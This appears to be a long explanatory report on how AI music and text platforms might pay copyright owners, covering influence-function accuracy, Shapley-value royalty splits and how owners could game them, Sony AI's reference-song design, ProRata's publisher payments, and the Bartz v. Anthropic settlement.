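The average true contribution in the audio experiment was 0.0042 per clip, with a standard deviation of 0.0059. At an SNR of 0.05, the error on one clip would have a standard deviation of about 0.026, six times the average contribution. But over a million clips with independent errors, the error in the total would be only about 0.6%.

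Bias wouldn't cancel out, and neither would errors that all the clips share because they come from one trained model. The wrong signs and differences in scale suggest that such errors are common. They are a good reason to distrust royalties based on these scores, separate from the danger in the economic model, which is that payments fluctuate. A fixed fee protects an owner from bias only if the parties set it without using the biased scores.

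### Exact influence, at a price

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding from their two experiments that the lack of precision is "a property of current ML broadly". In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated the influence function exactly, without approximating the Hessian. Their software works backwards through the training run from the finished model, adding up step by step how much a slight change in each example's weight would have changed a given output.

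They then removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same seed. For an image classifier, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the retrained models' results, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The exact scores were also the right size, whereas those from TRAK and EKFAC were off by at least a factor of ten.

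The drawback is that each output requires three to five training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to cover many outputs with less computation. For 500 outputs, one backward pass per output gave correlations of 0.91 on an image classifier and 0.995 on a small language model. With only 50 to 100 passes for all 500, their best method reached correlations of 0.34 to 0.55.

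They also found that the best way to spend a limited number of passes depends on the goal. With 100 passes on the image classifier, one method reproduced the sizes of the influences with an error of 16% but reached a correlation of only 0.34. A second method reached a correlation of 0.45, but its error was 78%. The first did well on the outputs with the largest influences, which dominate the total, while the second treated all outputs equally. The first would probably suit a royalty system better, because royalties require totals.

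There may be a shortcut for calculating royalties. Chen and colleagues note that a single backward pass can measure the influence of training data on any weighted sum of outputs. A platform that wants to divide a month's revenue could weight each output's loss by what the output earned, add up the weighted losses and run one pass. Using about as much compute as a few training runs, this would estimate each training track's influence on the month's outputs as a whole. It wouldn't show which tracks influenced a particular generated song, but the platform doesn't need that to divide the revenue.

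Nobody has shown that this method works for a commercial music generator. It needs the complete training record and a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. It also describes one particular model, so the answer might change with another seed. Its accuracy falls as more data is removed. In the image experiment, the correlation was 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed and 0.78 when 5% was. The effect of removing a whole catalogue of similar songs may be harder to predict than that of removing a random 5%.

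Model size also matters in the other direction. In the audio experiment, an average catalogue made up almost 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the scores ignored what Stable Audio Open had learned before fine-tuning. In a generator trained on tens of millions of songs, one artist's share would be thousands of times smaller and its effect much harder to detect. The major labels' catalogues would still be large enough to measure.

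### One contract for everybody

Zhang and colleagues warn that offering all creators the same contract when attribution is too imprecise for royalties can drive away valuable creators. Suppose the contract is worth $1,000 a month. A guitarist who could earn $600 by staying out will sign. A better-known guitarist who would give up $1,500 by licensing, perhaps because imitations would compete with her own records, will refuse. If her style is also hard to replace, the platform loses the catalogue it most needed.

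This argument depends on distinctive musicians having better alternatives, which the experiments didn't test. Plenty of unusual musicians earn very little and would sign. Distinctive music isn't necessarily easy to trace either, since the classical catalogue with the wrong sign under EKFAC was the most consistent in genre of the 22. The argument also doesn't favour royalties, because a fixed fee of $1,600 would keep the second guitarist without any attribution.

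Zhang and colleagues add that when several distinctive creators leave, the platform loses more than the sum of what it would lose from each departure alone. They reason that such creators complement each other, as when a reggae producer and a classical composer together make cross-genre music possible. But when creators are complements, the joint loss is smaller than that sum. If cross-genre songs earn $1,000 and need both catalogues, losing either one costs $1,000, so the separate losses sum to $2,000, while losing both costs only $1,000.

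When creators can replace each other, as the owners of two similar reggae catalogues can, losing both costs a platform more than the sum of losing each alone. A platform therefore has reason to worry about a whole scene leaving together. Leave-one-out scores would not show this loss, because they measure the effect of removing one creator at a time.

### Who should compute the scores

Royalties give creators a reason to tamper with their scores. Zhang and colleagues consider three ways creators might alter scores before reporting them to the platform. Adding random noise would only hurt creators, because they dislike risk. Raising every score would increase their income, unless inspections or penalties made it unprofitable. The third option is score smoothing, in which a creator whose true scores alternate between 1% and 3% reports 2% every month. The average payment stays the same and the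 risk disappears, so the creator is better off under any contract of this form with a positive royalty. Halving the swings would remove three quarters of the variance.

A statistical test can catch smoothing by checking whether the reported scores vary less than they should. The researchers calculate that, with 50 reports, the test has at least a 95% chance of detecting a creator who shrinks the swings by 30% or more. Collecting 50 reports takes more than four years if payments are monthly.

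Smoothing may do little harm at present. When the SNR is 0.05, about 95% of the variation in a score is error, and replacing the score with an average would often make the payment more accurate. In the paper's terms, the most a creator can gain by smoothing is SNR² times the loss from imprecise attribution, which is 0.25% of that loss at an SNR of 0.05 and 100% at an SNR of 1. A platform could also remove most of the temptation to smooth by paying on a yearly average. Inflated scores are the greater danger, because they take money from the platform or, where the pool is fixed, from other creators.

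The simplest protection is to keep payees away from the calculation. Zhang and colleagues suggest at one point that the platform should compute the scores, but the platform benefits from lower scores whenever they reduce royalties. It could pick whichever attribution method led to the lowest payments. Warner, Sureel's new owner, has a payee's interest in higher scores.

Elsewhere the researchers recommend an outside auditor or a collecting society. That body could run a retraining test like the one suggested above for STIM's small repertoire, without telling the platform in advance which catalogues it had chosen, and publish how well the scores predicted the size and sign of the results. Competition alone may not produce this evidence, because in the researchers' model of platforms competing for exclusive licences, a platform with the second-best attribution earns nothing from improving it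 until it overtakes the leader.

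## Dividing royalties by Shapley value, and how owners can game the split

Leave-one-out influence gives almost no credit to near-duplicates, so basing royalties on it could leave their owners with nothing. Suppose songs A and A′ are interchangeable and song B is unrelated to both. Training on A, A′ or both adds 6 to the value of an output, and training on B adds 4, so all three together are worth 10. Removing A or A′ alone leaves the value at 10, while removing B lowers it to 6. The leave-one-out scores for A, A′ and B are therefore 0, 0 and 4, and a platform that paid in proportion to them would give all the money to B's owner.

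The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a contributor's average added value over all orders in which the contributors could join. Three songs can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by A′ | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B, A′ | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, A, A′ | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
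| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Whichever of the two similar songs joins first gets the 6, and each joins first in half of the orders. The Shapley value also corrects leave-one-out when it assigns too much credit. If an output worth 10 needs two songs together, leave-one-out gives each 10, while the Shapley value gives each 5.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- The payments add up to the total value.
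- Two contributors who add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same payment.
- A contributor who adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- A contributor's value for two outputs together is the sum of its values for each.

Leave-one-out meets the last three conditions but not the first. The conditions are reasonable, but they leave out things a songwriter may care about. If A is the original and A′ is an imitation that somebody recorded a year later, each still gets 3, because the calculation doesn't account for who came first.

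### The Shapley Royalty Share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, apply the Shapley value to copyright owners. Each owner's catalogue counts as one contributor, and the value of a combination S of owners is

v(S) = log(p_S / p_0)

Here p_S is the probability that a model trained on the catalogues in S would generate the output, and p_0 is the same probability for a model trained only on public-domain material. The platform sets any negative Shapley values to zero, then divides each owner's value by the sum of all owners' values to get that owner's Shapley Royalty Share.

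Suppose owner A's catalogue alone makes an output 8 times as likely, owner B's alone makes it twice as likely, and both together make it 32 times as likely. The base-2 logarithms of these values are 3, 1 and 5. A's catalogue adds 3 when it is added first and 4 when it is added second, for an average of 3.5. B's adds 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5. If the user paid a dollar and all of it went to the owners, A would get 70 cents and B would get 30.

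As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the logarithm is a substitute for revenue, because nobody knows what a model trained on fewer catalogues would have earned. But without the first catalogue, the model might have generated a different song that the user liked just as much. The catalogue would then have added nothing to the platform's revenue, even though it made this particular song 16 times as likely.

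Wang and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning models on different combinations of a few owners' data. In one test the owners were four painters, Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The painter whose style a picture imitated got the largest share, and when a prompt asked for a mixture of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, all three got credit. A test with four brands' logos gave similar results. In a third test, the owners held five collections of text. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value and a collection of full medical papers also scored well, while the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

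The results are sensible, but the tests were easy, since Rembrandt and Picasso are simple to tell apart. There are also no independently known correct shares to compare the results with. The shares describe only what fine-tuning added, and the image model had probably already learned from famous paintings by all four artists.

A more troubling result for payment is that the shares came out nearly equal when the prompt asked for a Coca-Cola or DHL logo, which none of the four brands had supplied. Like Sureel's percentages, the shares always add up to 100%, so the four brands would divide the whole royalty for a logo that none of them helped create. Wang and colleagues present the nearly equal split as a strength, because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. A platform could avoid paying out the whole royalty in such cases by checking the Shapley values before converting them to shares,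 and paying little when all of them are close to zero.

The Shapley value can also set the developer's cut. Wang and colleagues treat the developer as one more contributor, without whom the catalogues produce nothing. In the example with A, A′ and B, the developer would get 6 of the 10, B would get 2, and A and A′ would get 1 each. If the songs didn't overlap, the developer would get half. Owners of similar music therefore lose money to the developer as well as to each other, and they may prefer to negotiate the split instead.

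### The number of models

An exact calculation needs a model for every combination of owners, including the one with no owners. Four owners have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and 20 owners have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Wang and colleagues expect their method to work best with a handful of owners, each large enough to affect the model noticeably.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market where companies buy data for making predictions. The platform approximates the Shapley value by sampling. It adds the owners one at a time in a random order, records how much each one contributes, then repeats this with new orders and averages the results. A hundred random orders of 20 owners would need about 1,900 models instead of a million.

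Sampling introduces noise. Song A adds 6 if it joins before A′ and 0 if it joins after. After 100 random orders, its estimated value of 3 would typically be off by 0.3, or 10%. Reducing the error to 1% would take 10,000 orders. Seed noise adds to this error.

Wang and colleagues also suggest calculating shares for a random sample of outputs and using the average to divide the day's income. This reduces the computation needed for scoring but not for training, since the same set of models can score any number of outputs. They mention another method, In-Run Data Shapley, which estimates Shapley values during a single training run and so avoids retraining.

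### Shell companies

Suppose two owners have equivalent catalogues, either of which is enough to teach a model a style. Each joins first half the time, so each gets half the money. If one owner divides its catalogue between two firms, and each part is still enough on its own, there are now three interchangeable firms. Each joins first a third of the time, so the owner of two collects two thirds of the money, even though the training data hasn't changed. If that owner split its catalogue among nine such firms, it would collect 90%.

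*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shell company attack. It proves that splitting increases an owner's expected total if each extra batch of data adds less than the one before and the decline gradually slows. Typical learning curves meet this condition.

The gain can be much smaller than in the extreme example. Suppose one batch of songs is worth 8, two are worth 12, three are worth 14 and four are worth 15. If two owners have two batches each, they get 7.5 apiece. If one of them registers its batches under separate firms, the other adds 12 when it joins first, 6 when it joins second and 3 when it joins last, so it gets the average, 7. The owner that split gets the remaining 8, which raises its share from 50% to about 53%.

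Splitting can also backfire. Suppose a model needs two batches of data to learn a style and gains nothing from a third. An owner with two batches gets all the royalties, and a rival with one gets nothing. If the larger owner splits into two firms, there are three firms with one batch each, and any two batches are enough. Each firm gets a third, so the larger owner's share falls to two thirds. In a case like this, small owners gain by merging, which is a legitimate reason to join a collecting society.

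When splitting increases an owner's royalties, other owners have a reason to split too. If both owners in the first example split in two, each gets half the royalties again, but the platform now has to train on 16 combinations instead of 4.

### Valuing each work separately

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for each work and adding up the values in each catalogue. An owner's total then doesn't depend on how anyone registers the works. In the example with four batches worth 15 together, each batch gets 3.75 and each owner gets 7.5, with or without shell companies. Lee and colleagues adapt Shapley's four conditions to groups, add this independence from grouping as a fifth, and prove that only their rule meets all five.

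They tested it on logos from Google, Sprite, Starbucks and Vodafone, with 30 images per brand. They treated each brand as one owner, then split Google and Sprite into two firms each, with 20 and 10 images. Under the Shapley Royalty Share, the split substantially increased the total shares of Google and Sprite. Each got a larger share than Vodafone even for images generated as Vodafone logos. Under the new rule, the shares remained stable.

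Grouping can change the results even when nobody is cheating. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues valued the medical records of 442 people by age group. When they calculated one Shapley value per group, the young, middle-aged and old groups could each come first, depending on how the records were divided. The new rule always put the young group first. A record company with several real subsidiaries creates the same difficulty, because a platform that values whole catalogues has to decide whether to count the company as one owner or several.

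Valuing each work separately greatly increases the number of contributors. Lee and colleagues reduce the computation by estimating an owner's total directly, without first estimating a value for each work. Their method still compares at least two models for every possible size of the training set. For the 28,000 pop excerpts in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, that would mean roughly 56,000 training runs for one owner, twice as many as exact leave-one-out would need to value every piece. A platform could use the method only by replacing retraining with a faster approximation, which would bring back the attribution errors the exact formula was supposed to avoid.

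The platform also has to define what counts as one work. If each track counts separately, an owner could cut a ten-minute recording into ten tracks, which is the shell company tactic on a smaller scale. Paying by the minute would prevent this.

### Copies

Copying is harder to stop. Lee and colleagues say their rule doesn't by itself protect against someone who duplicates another owner's valuable works, and they suggest removing duplicates before the calculation. This is easy for identical files but much harder for a new recording of the same tune or a song made to sound like a hit.

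Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a platform can't tell who is behind each entry, no rule can both resist copying and pay out all the money. In the example with two equivalent catalogues, if one owner enters a copy, the platform has to treat the three identical entries equally. If it pays out everything, each entry gets a third, so the copier gets two thirds. To keep the copier at one half, it can pay each entry at most a quarter, which leaves at least a quarter of the money unpaid. Three honest owners with equivalent catalogues would lose that money too.

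Their own solution reduces an entry's payment according to how similar it is to the others. With one setting, the copier's share falls from 18% to 9%, so copying is unprofitable. But even before anyone cheats, the two owners together get only 37% of the money. The penalty also makes sabotage possible, because the copy cuts the honest rival's share from 18% to under 5%. Such a penalty would be hard to defend in music, where honest songs in the same genre naturally resemble each other.

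*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) describes other rules that resist copying, including the Banzhaf value. This rule averages what an entry adds to every combination of the other entries, weighting each combination equally. In the example, it gives each of the three entries a quarter of the pool. If the platform then scales up the payments to distribute the whole pool, each entry gets a third and copying becomes profitable again.

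According to the same paper, a rule generally resists copying better if it gives more weight to what an entry adds to medium-sized and large combinations. A large combination probably contains the original already, in which case a copy adds nothing. Leave-one-out is the extreme case because it considers only the largest combination. It gives a copier nothing, but it also gave A and A′ nothing. The Shapley value pays honest owners of similar works because it counts what each work would add if the other were absent, and a copier can exploit this.

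### Altering the data itself

Score smoothing requires some control over the reported scores, but owners can also manipulate the scores just by changing their works. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), Xinhe Wang, Junwei Deng and colleagues made small changes to one supplier's data without access to the other suppliers' data or the attribution scores. They used the equal-shares rule from the music royalty study, which Deng also led, and gave an equal share to each of the top 100 training examples for each output.

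The changes raised the supplier's share of payments to between 1.9 and 6.4 times the original. In the most successful attack, a supplier with 1% of the data went from 1% of the payments to 6%. The attacks worked on influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to individual training examples. For Data Shapley, the share rose to between 1.9 and 2.9 times the original, but it was tested on a different dataset, so the smaller increase doesn't show that it is safer.

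Most of these tests used small image classifiers. The only text generator was a small model trained on Shakespeare, where payments rose to 2.6 times the original, and nobody tested a music generator. Still, the results suggest that eliminating measurement error wouldn't prevent all gaming, because some of the attacks exploit the tendency of unusual examples to have more influence. If an altered song really does influence the model more, even a perfect attribution method would give it a higher score, and the platform would have to decide whether to pay for that kind of influence.

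### Gaming in the music business

Existing music payments don't use Shapley values, but people are accused of gaming them too. In comments that the U.S. Copyright Office summarized for Congress, BMI alleged that Pro Music Rights, a newer performing rights organization, had greatly overstated its market share. Pro Music Rights claimed about 2 million works, including music from its own AI program, which was more than SESAC and GMR combined. BMI doubted that some of these were real musical works, citing titles such as "goodish mesothelioma". Another commenter, Sarah Weiser, alleged that the catalogue consisted largely of "fabricated works", many of them AI-generated or credited to shell companies belonging to the founder.

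BMI competes with Pro Music Rights, which didn't file a reply, and the Office made no finding. The alleged purpose of the padding also differed from that of a shell company attack, because a PRO that exaggerates its repertoire can charge bars and shops more for a licence.

BMI's comments also quote a 2020 court filing in which Spotify accused the founder of running a years-long campaign to generate artificial streams. Fake streams raise a song's payout because a streaming service divides money according to plays. If a song has 1,000 of a million plays, another 1,000 fake ones nearly double its share. GMR told the Office that some music users, who pay for the music, manipulate their data to understate how much they play.

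A streaming service can check for fake streams by looking for suspicious accounts, since either a person was listening or not. Fraud is harder to identify when a catalogue is divided among several firms, because the training data is the same whether the division is fraudulent or an ordinary corporate structure.

### Do exact formulas resist gaming better?

More exact formulas prevent some kinds of cheating but make others possible. The table compares four rules, assuming that scores are exact and that repeating a work doesn't change the model.

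| Payment rule | Splitting into several firms | Adding worthless works | Adding copies of one's own works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per work | No effect | Pays | Pays |
| Shapley value per catalogue | Often pays | No effect | Pays only under another name |
| Shapley value per work | No effect | No effect | Pays |
| Radio plays | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The Shapley value's clearest advantage over equal pay is that worthless works earn nothing. If somebody added 1,000 worthless tracks to a licence with 1,000 real ones, they would collect half the money under equal pay and none under an exact Shapley calculation.

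Noisy scores remove much of this protection. A worthless track's estimated value is positive about half the time, and the Shapley Royalty Share replaces negative values with zero, so the errors no longer cancel out. If the errors follow a bell curve and are typically as large as a real song's value, a worthless track would earn more than a third as much as a real song. A platform could reduce this overpayment by adding up each owner's values over the month before replacing negative totals with zero, but errors shared by all outputs would remain.

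None of the three tactics works when royalties are split by radio plays, because nothing an owner does to the training set changes what radio stations play. Radio plays are a poor measure of what a model learned, though, and an owner who could buy airplay could still cheat. A payment rule is harder to game when owners can't easily change the numbers it uses, and a crude rule may use numbers that are harder to change than those in an exact one.

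The Shapley value is therefore most defensible among a few large owners who have signed contracts. The platform can require them to disclose their subsidiaries, treat all the firms under common control as one owner, and check new works for copies. With so few owners, the calculation might also be feasible. A licence open to hundreds of thousands of songwriters would make both the checks and the calculation far harder, and a cheat could easily create a new firm or artist name.

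## Sony AI's proposal to pay for the songs a user selects

Influence scores and Shapley values both depend on working out what a model learned from each song. In *Attribution-by-Design*, Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding this step by having users choose existing songs for a music generator to work from and having the platform pay the songs' owners. All five researchers work at Sony AI, and Sony also owns one of the largest record companies. Two of them, Serrà and Mitsufuji, also worked on the music unlearning study by Choi and colleagues, so they have experience with the approach they are avoiding. The paper describes a design and contains no experiments.

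### The case against paying by training data

Morreale and colleagues sort existing attribution methods into two families. Corroborative methods compare a generated song with the training songs and credit the most similar ones. Predictive methods, which include TRAK and unlearning, estimate influence from the model's parameters or gradients.

Sony AI's researchers object to attributing outputs by similarity because similarity doesn't show causation. An output can sound more like song A than song B even though B did more to shape the model. Retraining experiments by Deng and colleagues support this.

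They argue against predictive methods on the grounds that a model's abstractions may have no equivalent in human reasoning, so researchers who look inside the model for the source of an output risk imposing their own logic on it. They conclude that such estimates are "at best, a biased notion of attribution or influence".

I find this second argument much weaker. Leave-one-out influence compares the outputs of two models, which doesn't require understanding how either one reasons. A drug trial can likewise show that a drug works before anyone knows why. Ilyas and Engstrom also predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly for small changes to the data, which would be strange if the process were inaccessible in principle.

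The practical objection is stronger. A songwriter can't check a royalty statement based on estimated influence, and neither can a court, because nobody will retrain a commercial model to settle a dispute. Morreale and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes attribution to training data an unsuitable basis for enforceable payment.

### Two datasets and two kinds of attribution

Sony AI's alternative uses two separate sets of songs. The model learns from the training set, and the inference set is a catalogue that users can draw on when they generate music. (Inference means running a trained model.) A song can be in both sets, one or neither.

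Training-time attribution measures how much a song contributed to forming the model, while inference-time attribution measures how much a song from the catalogue contributed to a particular output. The researchers consider the first intractable and build their system on the second.

The owner of each song decides how the platform may use it. Permissions are off by default, and an owner can withdraw them later. The paper gives four example songs:

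| Song number | Whole song as reference | Single elements, such as the guitar | Saving the result privately | Non-commercial release | Commercial release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17189 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 17193 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 17194 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 17196 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the four owners allows training, so all the songs that this catalogue offers as references would be new to the model.

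### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user wants a gentle folk song for a wedding video and plans to sell the video.

The user first chooses the reference songs. They can browse by genre or search by title, but someone who doesn't know any folk songs can type a description instead. A retrieval model converts the description and every song in the catalogue into lists of numbers, then shows the songs whose numbers are closest to the description's. The user listens to a few and picks song 17189 for its guitar and song 17193 for its voice.

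Morreale and colleagues stress that similarity only helps the user find candidates and that the user makes the final choice. But these users choose from the songs on the list, so a song that the retrieval model never shows to anyone can't earn anything from them. Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that the model may handle rare or unfamiliar music badly.

The second step is verification. The owner of song 17193 allows it to be used only as a whole, so the system blocks the request to borrow its voice and suggests permitted songs. The user switches to song 17194. Its owner allows the use of single elements but not commercial release, so the system blocks the request again, and the user decides to release the video for free.

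In the third step, an encoder turns both songs into tokens, the units of music that the generator processes. It labels one song "guitar" and the other "voice", and the generator produces a new song from them. Morreale and colleagues admit that musical elements are hard to separate, since a guitar part also carries rhythm and harmony. They suggest training the model on examples that combine labelled elements from different songs.

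The last step is compensation. The system logs the songs and their intended use, and the price is higher for commercial release than for private use. The platform also embeds data in the finished song so that the owners can claim a share if it later earns money elsewhere.

The compensation rule doesn't set prices or specify how to divide a payment between two songs. If the owners' share is $1, the platform could pay 50 cents for each song. One interface sketched in the paper lets users give reference songs different weights, so if a user chose 70% and 30%, the platform could divide the payment the same way. But the weights are instructions to the model, and its output may not reflect them.

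### What the log can't settle

The log records exactly which songs the user supplied, and an owner or a court could check it. The system therefore determines which songs could have contributed through the user's request, but not how much each one changed the result, because that depends on what the generator does with it. Morreale and colleagues claim more than this when they say that their system "precisely determines the contribution of reference songs prior to generation".

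Kim and colleagues tested this on two generators that produce single instrument parts. Each generator took a short recording to imitate and a mix of other instruments to fit in with. The researchers swapped one input at a time and regenerated the part.

In the researchers' own system, MixAudio, replacing the short recording changed the tone of the new part. The tone's similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, about as high as for a recording the system had used from the start. Replacing the mix changed the harmony. Its correlation with the new mix rose from 0.00 to 0.21, which is also the level of a genuine match. Some of the change in harmony may have come from the key and beat information, which the researchers swapped along with the mix.

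The output of the other generator, ACE-Step, followed the short recording but largely did not follow the harmony of the mix. The correlation was at most 0.10 for every mix the researchers supplied. A platform that paid for harmony based on a log of ACE-Step's inputs would pay songwriters whose harmony had hardly any effect on the output, even though the log would be accurate.

Measuring the effect of a reference song takes far less computation than measuring the effect of a training song, because a platform can run the finished model again without the reference instead of retraining it. For two references, the platform would calculate the probability of the generated song with both, with each alone and with neither. Those four probabilities are enough to calculate an exact Shapley split. Morreale and colleagues don't propose this, but it would fill the gap in their compensation rule.

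If the run with neither reference shows that the model would have been nearly as likely to generate the same song, the references added little, and most of what the user is paying for came from the training data.

In the wedding example, the user chose a guitar and a voice but no melody or rhythm. Morreale and colleagues offer two ways to supply the missing elements. The generator can rely on its training, in which case the log doesn't show where the melody came from, or the system can automatically pick more songs from the catalogue and pay for those too. The second option produces a fuller log, but the model still needs its training to turn any reference into music.

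A generator can also reproduce a training track that nobody supplied. Kim and colleagues compared 994 generated parts with MixAudio's training data and found one that copied a recording whose owner wasn't in the log. When they repeated the request with eight new random seeds, every output contained the copy. The case came from the half of the sample that reused exact inputs from training, where copying is most likely, and the other half produced none. Three of the researchers judged the matches themselves. They listened only to parts that software had flagged and left out bass, drums and vocals, so the true number could be higher.

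### Who pays the training contributors?

If a generator was trained on a million songs and a user selects two, this system pays the owners of those two. The other owners get nothing from the request, although the generator couldn't have made music without training data.

Morreale and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. Their framework would require developers to license training works, so the owners would at least have a contract. They suggest two interim ways to pay those owners: a flat rate for everyone whose catalogue went into training, or royalties based on predictive estimates. They think the estimates "might still provide a fairer basis" than a flat rate.

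That seems inconsistent with the earlier argument that such estimates are inadequate for enforceable payment. It may also be wrong, since dividing money by scores that correlate with true influence at less than 0.5 can be less accurate than dividing it equally. The proposal seems more workable with a flat rate for training, like STIM's equal division of its training fee, and logged payments for references. The parties would still have to negotiate how to split each dollar between training and references, because the log doesn't contain that information.

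The researchers add that the encoders and retrieval models in such a system are also trained on people's work, and that the creators of that work should get some compensation too. They accept that some artists will earn nothing from user selections. To help these artists, they suggest public funds, collective licences and biasing the retrieval model towards neglected artists.

### Paying publishers for retrieved documents

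ProRata, an American company, already runs a similar system for text. Its answer engine uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Tobitt (2025), in *Prorata*, reports that the company had almost 100 agreements covering more than 500 titles, all on the same terms and with no upfront payment. It later signed a deal with a collective representing 99% of Danish news organizations, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026).

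ProRata breaks each answer into claims, looks for matching claims in its source documents and calculates each source's share. The company keeps half the advertising revenue and divides the other half among the publishers in proportion to their contributions, as its chief business officer explains (Jansen, in *Where to next*).

Suppose an answer earns two cents and contains ten claims. Six match a newspaper, three match a magazine and one matches nothing. ProRata keeps one cent. If it ignores the unmatched claim, the newspaper gets two thirds of the other cent and the magazine gets one third. The company says it records unsupported claims, but its description doesn't include what happens to their share of the money.

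When several publishers carry the same fact, ProRata also considers who reported it first, according to CJR's *A Cash Infusion from Chatbots?* (2025). This rewards original reporting, but the fact in the answer may have come from a later article or from the model's training. Matching claims to documents is a corroborative method, with the same weakness that Morreale and colleagues see in musical similarity. ProRata reduces this problem by comparing the answer with licensed documents instead of all the model's training data.

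ProRata calls its attribution auditable, and a publisher can inspect the matched passages. But the company gives no error rate in its account of the method, and there seems to be no published test of its percentages. Like the music log, the system covers only outputs, and Tobitt reports that ProRata treats payment for training as a separate problem.

The closest published test is of a different method, *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), which divides credit among retrieved documents by Shapley value. To avoid trying every combination of documents, it values a set by adding up the highest document score for each point in the answer. If one document scores 1 on a point and another scores 0.4, the pair is worth 1, and the Shapley values are 0.8 and 0.2.

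The shortcut attributed answers about as well as the exact calculation on three collections of questions that require combining facts from several documents. It used as little as a ninth of the resources that earlier methods needed for the same accuracy. A publisher could still dispute whether payment should go to the best document for each point.

Larger companies disclose less. Google is testing payments to publishers whose content "significantly" contributes to its AI answers. Participants see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculates it, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026) in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that the sums range from under $1,000 for some sites to more than $1 million a year for one early participant.

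Any such scheme needs a rule for which retrieved documents qualify for payment. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) cites research finding that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves make it into its final answers, and points out that the uncited pages can still shape what the model writes. Paying only for cited pages would therefore leave out some that influenced the answer, but paying for every retrieved page would include some that had no effect on it.

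Some answers don't use retrieval. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues examined about 14,000 conversations with chatbots that could search the web. Google's Gemini answered without fetching any page 34% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 24%. A system that pays for retrieved documents would pay nobody for those answers, even when the model had learned the facts from a newspaper.

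## Two copyright cases that did not need influence to be measured

A list of downloaded files, like a log of reference songs, can determine who gets paid without any estimate of influence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, such a list was the basis for a $1.5 billion settlement. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court relied instead on song lyrics that ChatGPT returned when asked.

### Bartz v. Anthropic: paying for pirated copies

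Thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, in 2024. They accused it of downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In the summer of 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate sites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first finding rested on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The question of how Anthropic got its copies remained for trial, but the two sides agreed to settle that August.

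*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 July 2026) sets out which books qualify. Anthropic must have downloaded the book from one of the two libraries, and the book must have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Its owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. That registration must have come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The final list has 482,460 works.

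Each of the 482,460 listed works gets an equal share of the $1.5 billion, or about $3,109 before costs. The shares are based on which works Anthropic copied, not on what a model learned from them, so a famous novel that thousands of users ask Claude to imitate gets the same amount as an obscure gardening manual. The list identifies works by registration number, so a book that Anthropic downloaded from both libraries counts once.

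The pirated copies may have contributed nothing to Claude. Anthropic states in the settlement that no part of either dataset was in the training data of any language model it released commercially, although news reports, including the Associated Press story, often say it trained Claude on them. If Anthropic's statement is true, removing the pirated files would leave the outputs of its commercial models unchanged, yet the copyright owners still get about $3,000 per book. Claude may have learned from other copies of the same books, but the payments aren't based on that.

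### Objections to equal shares

STIM also divides its training fee equally, but an author could object that this is unfair when some books are far more valuable than others. American copyright law partly answers this objection by letting courts award statutory damages, a sum per infringed work that doesn't require proof of loss. For deliberate infringement, the range is $750 to $150,000, and courts rarely award the maximum, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025). The settlement pays the same amount for each book it covers, about four times the minimum. A trial might have led to higher awards for some books than others, but it might also have ended with no payment.

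Authors who thought their books were worth more could leave the settlement and sue separately. The court counted 350 valid, timely requests to leave, covering 1,802 works, or about 0.4% of the list. This low share doesn't prove that everyone else liked equal shares, since a separate lawsuit is expensive and $3,000 is easy to collect.

The court also received 54 objections or comments. Many called the total too low. Only two challenged the plan for dividing the money, and both concerned how it handled disputes between authors and publishers, not the equal payment per book. One objector wanted Anthropic to name its sources in Claude's outputs, and another wanted it to delete its models. The court replied that this settlement could not provide such remedies.

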